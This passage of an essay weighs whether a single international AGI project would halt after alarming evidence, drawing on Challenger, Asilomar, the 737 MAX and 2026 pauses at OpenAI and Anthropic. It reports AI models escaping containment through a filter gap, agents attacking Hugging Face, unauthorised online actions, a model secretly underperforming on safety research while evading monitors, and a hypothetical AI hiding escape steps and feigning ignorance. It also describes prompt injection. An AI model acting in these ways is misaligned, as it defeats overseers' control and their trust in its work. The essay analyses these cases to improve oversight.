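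People who think nobody should build AGI yet would mostly not apply to MAGIC, and employees who lost confidence in the project would tend to leave. *One week in AI safety* (2026) reports that in February Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Each such departure leaves the remaining staff more confident on average, even if nobody has changed their mind. Today a researcher who leaves an AI company can join another or criticise their former employer in public. MAGIC's researchers could not take similar jobs elsewhere, so leaving would mean giving up the field.

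Daniel Kokotajlo's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, April 2025) makes the fullest case against a closed project. He uses "AGI" to mean a system that at least matches the best humans at every cognitive task. He guessed that companies usually announced a new capability three to nine months after they had it. He expects the first developer of AGI to keep it secret for longer, for fear of a public backlash, a faster race or a government shutdown, and to use it in the meantime to build stronger systems.

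In that case, Kokotajlo argues, only a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the system was aligned. A similarly small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which concerns to take seriously. The White House would hesitate to consult outside experts, because any of them might leak. If somebody inside exposed a problem, the President might see that person as a traitor rather than a whistleblower. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a misaligned system that its makers believe to be aligned. If the system were aligned, the same few people would have unprecedented power.

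He used to think openness would make the race worse. He changed his mind because he now believes rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will find out what is happening even if the American public does not, just as the Soviet Union found out about the Manhattan Project.

He would therefore have developers publish how capable their internal systems are and why they think those systems are safe. They would let employees criticise the safety argument in public without asking permission. They would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers closely monitored access to the models. Suppose that each of 50 insiders had a 1% chance of noticing a particular flaw, while each outsider, knowing less, had only a 0.1% chance. The insiders would find it with a probability of

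1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%,

and 10,000 outsiders would almost certainly find it. These numbers are invented, and real reviewers often miss the same things. But they show why many moderately informed critics may be worth more than a few experts. Kokotajlo accepts that the same small group would still make the decisions.

### The case for closed doors

Kokotajlo concedes that developers should keep the weights secret, since terrorists might use them, and supporters of a closed project can build on this point. Outsiders with access to a model can learn a good deal about how to copy it. Attackers may learn from a detailed safety report which safeguards are weak. If progress depends on a few ideas that are easy to remember, as Scher's work on verification suggests, a project that lets in thousands of researchers may not keep its lead for long.

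But a project can keep a machine secret and still publish the argument that it is safe. In 2008, before starting the Large Hadron Collider, CERN published a study of whether the collider might create black holes or other objects that could destroy the Earth. Four of the study's five authors worked at CERN, so it was not an independent review. But any physicist could check their reasoning, whereas the calculations about igniting the atmosphere stayed secret until long after the first atomic bomb test. An AGI project would find this harder, because an argument for a system's safety might reveal how the system works.

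A multinational project may also be less insular than a national one because its scientists would come from countries with different laws, universities and attitudes to risk. If the director ignored a warning from a British or Japanese researcher, the researcher could take it to a government that did not depend on the host country. If each member country appointed and paid its own safety staff, the director could not easily silence them all.

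This is an advantage, although the O-ring story suggests that it would not be enough. NASA and Thiokol were separate organisations, and people in both saw the danger. Engineers at Marshall objected to the joint in the late 1970s, but Thiokol defended it. In 1986 Thiokol's engineers objected to the launch, which Marshall's managers defended. Neither group of engineers had the authority to insist. In a consortium, officials might also discount a warning because of its source. If a Chinese scientist asked for a delay, American officials might suspect that China wanted time to catch up.

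### The same habits at competing companies

The security researcher Johann Rehberger has applied Vaughan's idea to AI companies. Willison (2025), who discusses Rehberger's essay, had long worried about "prompt injection", an attack in which somebody hides instructions in an email or web page and an AI system that reads them obeys. Developers know about this weakness and have no complete remedy, but they keep connecting AI systems to people's email and files. Rehberger worries that companies that get away with this will make it part of their culture. Willison asks whether anyone will care before an attack causes serious economic harm.

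This is good evidence that companies sell products with a known fault, but not of everything Vaughan found at NASA. She could follow the change in standards from one review to the next because the commission had collected the memos and taken testimony. Outsiders have no comparable record of how an AI company decides to train or release a model. OpenAI's response to an attack by its agents on Hugging Face is also some evidence against the comparison, because the company paused part of its work, while NASA never grounded the shuttle over the O-rings before the accident.

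Competition also lets companies lower their standards by treating each other's behaviour as normal. When OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A monopoly would not have this excuse. It could also be more open than a company can, because its openness would not help a lawful competitor. Kokotajlo's proposals would therefore be easier for a single project to adopt than for the companies he addressed them to, as long as the ban on secret projects worked.

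On the other hand, a monopoly would have no rivals to expose its carelessness and could compare itself only with its own past. Member governments could reduce this danger by keeping control of the original safety standards and requiring reviewers to judge every new system against them rather than against what the project last accepted. They could also give an outside body the authority that NASA's safety office never received.

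A monopoly may also face pressure to hurry. In the early 1980s the United States planned to launch almost all its satellites on the shuttle, and the commission found that this reliance on one vehicle put "relentless pressure" on NASA to fly more often. By 2003 the International Space Station also depended on the shuttle, so any launch delay held up the station. If one of several AI companies stops work, its customers can switch to another, but members of a consortium who relied on its products would have no other supplier. Each member would therefore have a reason to accept one more anomaly rather than stop work.

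## Would a single project stop after alarming evidence?

A project with a monopoly could stop without being overtaken, but it might not. Suppose its newest system did something alarming, such as trying to copy its weights to a computer outside the site. Five things would have to go right for the project to stop long enough to deal with the danger.

| Step | What has to happen | How it can go wrong |
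|---|---|---|
| Detect | A person or a monitoring system notices the danger | The AI system hides it, or nobody is looking |
| Report | The news reaches people who can order a halt | A manager shortens it, or a researcher fears breaking the secrecy rules |
| Believe | Those people accept that the danger is real | They take it for an ordinary bug |
| Decide | They order a halt | They want results, or cannot agree |
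| Hold | Work stays stopped until somebody has dealt with the danger | Staff drift back to work, or member states lose patience |

Before the Challenger launch, engineers warned their managers of the danger, but the warning never reached the officials who made the final decision to launch.

A halt needs all five steps, so their chances multiply. If the project had an 80% chance of success at each step, and the steps were independent, the chance of a halt would be

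0.8⁵ ≈ 33%.

The 80% is only an illustration, but a project that was fairly good at every step could fail to act on two warnings out of three. To have a 90% chance of stopping, it would have to succeed about 98% of the time at each step. Perfect detection would raise the chance of stopping only to 41% if the other steps stayed at 80%.

The steps are probably not independent, because clear evidence is easier to report, believe and act on. Suppose the evidence is clear half the time, giving each step a 95% chance of success, and unclear the other half, giving each step a 65% chance. The average chance per step is still 80%, but the chance of a halt rises to 44%. The project would stop after 77% of the clear warnings and only 12% of the unclear ones.

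### Four rivals who must all stop

If four competing developers each had a 60% chance of stopping, and their decisions were independent, the chance that all four would stop is

0.6⁴ ≈ 13%.

On these figures, the single project is about two and a half times as likely to stop as all four companies are. The comparison favors the companies, because a 60% chance of each one stopping implies about a 90% chance at each of the five steps. If each company had the same 33% chance as the project, all four would stop about 1% of the time.

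But the calculation leaves out several things that would help the companies. They would often see similar evidence from similar systems, so their judgements would be correlated. Suppose each company stops 95% of the time when the evidence is clear and 25% of the time when it is unclear, and each kind of evidence is equally common. Each company still stops 60% of the time on average, but all four now stop 41% of the time, close to the 44% for the single project.

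A regulator with the power to halt every company could do so with one order, so it would have to complete the five steps only once. Rivals may also publish evidence that a monopoly would keep secret. The calculation also counts three halts out of four as a failure, which is right if the fourth company goes on to build the same dangerous system, but too harsh if only one company's method was dangerous.

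The single project's advantage therefore depends mostly on whether the alternative includes a regulator that can stop everyone. The advantage could be large without such a regulator but might be small with one, and the single project would have fewer outsiders looking for faults.

### A bug or a warning

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, questioned in a 2024 post whether catching an AI trying to escape would persuade its developer to stop using it. He imagined a company whose AIs do almost all its research. Staff catch the AI taking complicated, disguised steps that would have given it access to a poorly guarded data centre. When they confront it, it feigns ignorance. Somebody proposes withdrawing the model, which would set the company back by months. A colleague replies that every earlier case of crazy behaviour turned out to be something silly and easy to fix.

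The colleague's argument has some merit. Someone who had seen 50 strange incidents, all harmless, might put the chance that the next one is serious at 1 in 52, or about 2%, using a standard rule for estimating from a run of identical results. A manager who thought mainly about the lost time would find a halt of several months excessive, but the halt would be easy to justify if a serious incident could mean the end of human control. In Shlegeris's scenario, competitors are using equally capable AIs, which gives the developer an excuse to continue. A single project would not have that excuse, but it would have the same history of harmless bugs.

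A finding OpenAI reported in November 2026 can be read either way. Staff had noticed its GPT-6 Astra model abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles during safety research. In a controlled comparison on matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research and about 16% when it described it as making AI more capable. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap.

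The alarming reading is that an AI system was secretly hampering research meant to keep AI under control. A milder reading is that the model objected to some of the work, since the drop was associated with its ethical doubts and some of the tasks involved things like teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI thought that an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of these cases. The problem would then be the concealment, which more training might correct. But OpenAI did not find the exact cause, the gap had grown during training, and its monitors mostly missed the behaviour. A project that relied on AI for its safety research could therefore get worse evidence about danger without knowing it.

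Officials would struggle to settle such disputes. Nate Soares of MIRI expects one team to point out how rarely its AI says bad words, another to report that its AI can't yet deceive people, and a third to promise that its AIs will inform on one another. He thinks officials would be basically unable to decide which teams could go ahead, and how far.

Vannevar Bush, the engineer who oversaw American war research, had a similar problem in 1941. The physicists who told him that an atomic bomb was urgent also wanted him to fund the work. He added engineers to the scientific review, hoping for practical estimates of the time and cost, but they refused to give any because they had too little data. Arthur Compton eventually suggested three to five years and some hundreds of millions of dollars, and nobody objected. He was about right on the time, but the cost came to nearly $2 billion. Bush could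 at least fund fairly cheap experiments to find out whether a chain reaction would work, whereas there may be no small experiment that reveals whether a superintelligence would stay obedient.

### Why a halt is hard to keep

Many developers hope to use weak AI to learn how to align stronger AI, increase its capabilities step by step, and pause if the next step looks too dangerous. Raemon (2023), in *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard*, argues that people have debated the technical parts of this plan but neglected the organisation that would carry it out. In Raemon's view, an indefinite pause has to be a real possibility before every step, and everyone with power in the organisation, including the engineers who do the hardest thinking, has to treat being ready to stop as one of their main jobs.

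Raemon, who helps run the online forum LessWrong, gives several reasons why projects seldom stop after alarming evidence. Careful work is annoying, so staff who don't believe in the risk will follow the rules only nominally and look for ways around them. People also find it hard to notice a danger when noticing it would mean giving up a major plan. Once work stops, managers have many idle staff. Those told to do nothing become demoralized, while those told to find something useful to do may carry on making the system more capable. Planning proper work for them takes time that managers need to think about the dangerous system. Staff who fear for their jobs may press for an early restart, and those who disagree with the pause can leave and continue the work elsewhere.

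This argument rests mainly on Raemon's experience of trying to change how groups behave, and Raemon doubts it will convince people whose experience differs. There is little outside evidence. An Iowa hospital group reported far fewer serious accidents after an eight-year effort. If an AGI project founded in 2027 took as long to become reliable, it would not be ready until 2035. A former laboratory worker told Raemon that biologists tried to get their experiments placed in the lowest safety category they could argue for. The staff of an AGI project might do the same.

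A single project would face one less obstacle to stopping, because staff could not leave to do the same work elsewhere if the ban on rivals held. But inertia would probably be worse, because thousands of employees and several governments would be expecting results. At Los Alamos, apparently only Rotblat left on moral grounds. The project could decide in advance what everyone would do during a halt and promise to keep paying them.

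### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced work twice in 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it immediately cut off research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes this pause to both the attack and early evidence that Astra might be capable of very serious cyberattacks. When the company announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff tried smaller ones.

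OpenAI made the restart conditional on stronger isolation and wider monitoring. It estimated that the monitoring would add roughly 20% to the cost of running the monitored models. Staff are also expected to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof on Thiokol's engineers, who were expected to show that the launch was unsafe. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its new secure systems first, so some researchers had useful work in the meantime.

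The next escape came on 20 September, about five weeks later. An internal research model found a gap in the filter on internet addresses and used it to contact an outside chatbot for help with a research question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run went on for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

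This time OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models and stopped running them with tools. The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Before restarting, the company had to check its repairs and run more simulated attacks. It also abandoned the training run of the model that had escaped and planned a new one, which is a bigger sacrifice than a delay. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the company expected to "hit pause" again as other problems emerged.

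Detection and reporting worked well in September, but the order to stop did not take effect. OpenAI has since built a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision. The output also stops if that system breaks down, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. A single project should copy this design, because a shutdown that depends on everything working is least reliable in an emergency.

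Anthropic was slower to act. In August it argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, citing a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. By 1 September it had paused some training after incidents of its own and resumed most of the work under new safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes two of the incidents. In one, an outside company had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. In the other, Britain's AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test. In both, the models were running without their normal cybersecurity safeguards, so the incidents may exaggerate the danger from released models.

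These pauses are evidence that developers can stop while rivals are close behind. Competition may even have helped, since Fortune (2026) observed that the two companies seemed to be competing over which took safety more seriously as both prepared to sell shares to the public. A monopoly would have no prospective investors to compete for in this way.

However, each pause was short and dealt mainly with a security fault that engineers knew how to repair. The companies set their own terms for restarting and decided when they had met them. The events of 2026 did not test what would happen if a project found signs of misalignment. It might not know how to fix the problem, and would then have to tell its owners that it could not say when work would resume.

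### An estimate just under the threshold

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less confident in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). There, its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it considered a speed-up above 2 plausible.

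METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI, read both versions. It calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after the review appeared, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

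Nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. If the people who want to continue also make the estimate, they can usually find an honest reason to put it below the threshold. A single project could reduce this problem by treating a threshold as crossed unless the evidence clearly shows otherwise.

Outside reviewers caught the discrepancy, but according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted a majority of the most informative evidence from the public report to avoid helping other developers go faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations anyway. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of an earlier review, but it made no redactions, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*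 (2026).

A monopoly would have less reason to redact so much, though it would still fear theft. The companies have begun to let outsiders assess their work. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations, including METR, would examine the company's alignment and monitoring on site, with procedures for resolving disputes and talking to employees.

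### Biologists in 1974 and Boeing in 2019

The strongest precedent for stopping early comes from biology. In July 1974 eleven American scientists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford, published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different species. They feared that bacteria carrying genes for toxins, antibiotic resistance or tumour viruses might escape from a laboratory. The experiments had not harmed anybody, and the eleven had no power to enforce their request, but researchers seem to have respected it. In February 1975 about 140 researchers met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions matched to each experiment's estimated danger, and to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments.

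So competitors stopped because of a theoretical danger, without a monopoly or a law. But they gave up little by stopping. Few laboratories could do the experiments, there was no industry yet, and everyone knew that a meeting would soon reconsider the pause. The danger also turned out to be smaller than many had feared, and the US government began relaxing its rules within a few years. James Watson came to regret signing the letter. If an AGI project halted for a false alarm, its members might be less willing to halt the next time.

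An episode after the moratorium is some evidence against Soares's pessimism about officials. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. It appointed a panel of residents, who listened to scientists on both sides for months and then recommended letting the work proceed with extra precautions. But the residents had to judge whether laboratories could contain bacteria, which is much easier than judging whether an AI system is aligned.

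The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found the Boeing 737 MAX a harder case. In October 2018, one of these new airliners crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people, after software that relied on a single faulty sensor kept pushing its nose down. In December, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. But it let the planes keep flying, with new instructions to pilots, while Boeing changed the software. In March 2019, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157.

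The FAA had identified and quantified the danger but let the aircraft keep flying. Even after the second crash, it said on 12 March that it saw no basis for a grounding. China had grounded the aircraft on 11 March, and European regulators did so on 12 March. The FAA followed on 13 March. The foreign regulators knew less about the aircraft, but they had less reason to defend the FAA's original approval.

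Once in place, the grounding held, even though Boeing repeatedly forecast an early return. The FAA did not let American airlines fly the aircraft again until November 2020, 20 months after the grounding began. European regulators approved it in January 2021, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until 2023. Boeing could not lift the ban itself, and no single government could lift it for everyone. Airlines could also fly other aircraft in the meantime, whereas a consortium's members would have no such substitute.

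A worldwide AGI project would have no foreign regulators to embarrass it. Its members could create similar pressure by keeping their own safety institutes and letting each institute suspend the project's systems in its own country.

### Duties to report and triggers for a pause

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes remedies for a project run by the US government, based on interviews with experts. Most would also suit a consortium. Technical staff would have to report a model's dangerous capabilities to the project's leaders, its auditors and a separate team that monitors risk. They would report at regular intervals, such as every quarter, whenever a model showed an ability on a set list, and whenever effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, had grown by a set factor. When the paper was written, the companies' policies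 used factors of 2 at OpenAI, 4 at Anthropic and 6 at Google DeepMind. Over a hundredfold increase in effective compute, those factors would require six, three and two reports respectively.

Staff would have to report danger at a lower level than would trigger a pause, so that leaders had time to prepare. For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system American intelligence agencies have used since 1959 to alert the President. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A similar system would be a great improvement on what happened at NASA, but an escape like OpenAI's in September can be over within three hours, so staff would need the authority to stop a system first and report it afterwards.

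She would also give researchers a protected way to dissent. Someone else could present a researcher's objection to keep the researcher anonymous, and the project would have to resolve it, not just record it. The US State Department has had a dissent channel since 1971, and its record suggests that being heard is not enough. In July 2021, diplomats in Kabul used it to warn that the Afghan government could soon fall. The Secretary of State read the cable, but most of the evacuation still took place after Kabul fell a month later. Anonymity would also be hard to preserve in an AGI project if only a few dozen people could have known about a fault.

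Preset triggers for a pause are meant to spare developers from having to make the decision under pressure. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development among the features that many companies' policies share. OpenAI's policy was tested in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the policy commits the company to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the "Critical" level until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that its model Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity. It paused many of Astra's training and evaluation runs but continued others that met its new requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model was Critical and described the stronger safeguards for its release, which followed that month.

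The trigger had some effect, since the company stopped part of the work and tightened its security. But the company also wrote the threshold, judged when the model had crossed it, and wrote the standard for continuing work. If the policy is read literally, the company could end the halt by specifying safeguards, although the policy separately requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development.

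Under the plan in *Safety Features*, the project would also stop at formal checkpoints until its staff had made an affirmative safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the next stage is safe. OpenAI moved towards this during its September pause. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but describes full safety cases as an aspiration because AI is harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

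Checkpoints put the burden of proof on those who want to continue, which helps when the evidence is ambiguous. They help most if the project also says in advance what would count as bad news. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests it track cheating, deception and how easily people bypass safeguards. If the remedies for these problems keep working as models grow, alignment is probably easier than people feared. If they stop working, the project's leaders should be prepared to abandon the plan to build AGI quickly. Leaders who had agreed to such a test before seeing the results would find it harder to dismiss each failure as a bug.

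### Who may halt and who may restart

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a safety advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees them. Hastings-Woodhouse would give more power to a board of technical experts, which would have legal authority from Congress to approve or forbid each new training run. This arrangement is better because the director could not overrule the experts. But if the President or the founding governments could easily replace the board, it might not use its authority for long.

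The recent pauses and the two earlier halts differ most in who controlled the restart.

| Halt | What prompted it | How long it lasted | Who decided to restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A theoretical danger | About seven months | The researchers themselves |
| Boeing 737 MAX in the United States, 2019–20 | Two crashes and 346 deaths | 20 months | The FAA |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | The Hugging Face attack and evidence about Astra | Two weeks, longer for some work | OpenAI |
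| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Unauthorised actions during tests | Most work had resumed by 1 September | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | A model's escape to the internet | 11 days | OpenAI |

There is a good case for letting many people order a halt and making a restart depend on several of them agreeing. Suppose three independent reviewers each have a 60% chance of recognising a real danger. If any one of them can stop the project, the chance of a halt is

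1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94%,

but if all three must agree, it is only 0.6³ ≈ 22%. Now suppose that each has a 20% chance of wrongly approving a restart. If any one approval is enough, a mistaken restart has a 49% chance. If all three must approve, the chance is less than 1%. Real reviewers would share some blind spots, so the true difference would be smaller.

Letting any one of several reviewers stop a run would cause more false alarms. If three reviewers each had an independent 5% chance of stopping a safe run, they would stop about 14% of safe runs. Some members of a consortium might also order halts dishonestly, to extract favours or to catch up in secret, and MacAskill's shared kill switches would make this easier.

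The length of a halt could depend on who ordered it. Any senior safety researcher, or any member's safety institute, might be able to stop a run for a week or two without permission. The board would then have to confirm the halt or let it lapse. A confirmed halt would have no end date, because impatient members could otherwise wait for it to expire. The director would have to apply to restart, as Boeing did, and people who neither ran the project nor depended on its products would judge the application.

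People with no stake in restarting the project would be hard to find if every member government relied on it. The group that decides on restarts could include scientists from countries that receive a fixed payment whether or not the project continues. It could also publish its reasons for every restart, with sensitive details removed, so that outsiders could object. OpenAI has said it will press for international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Under this arrangement, it would have to accept someone else's decision about when its own work could restart.
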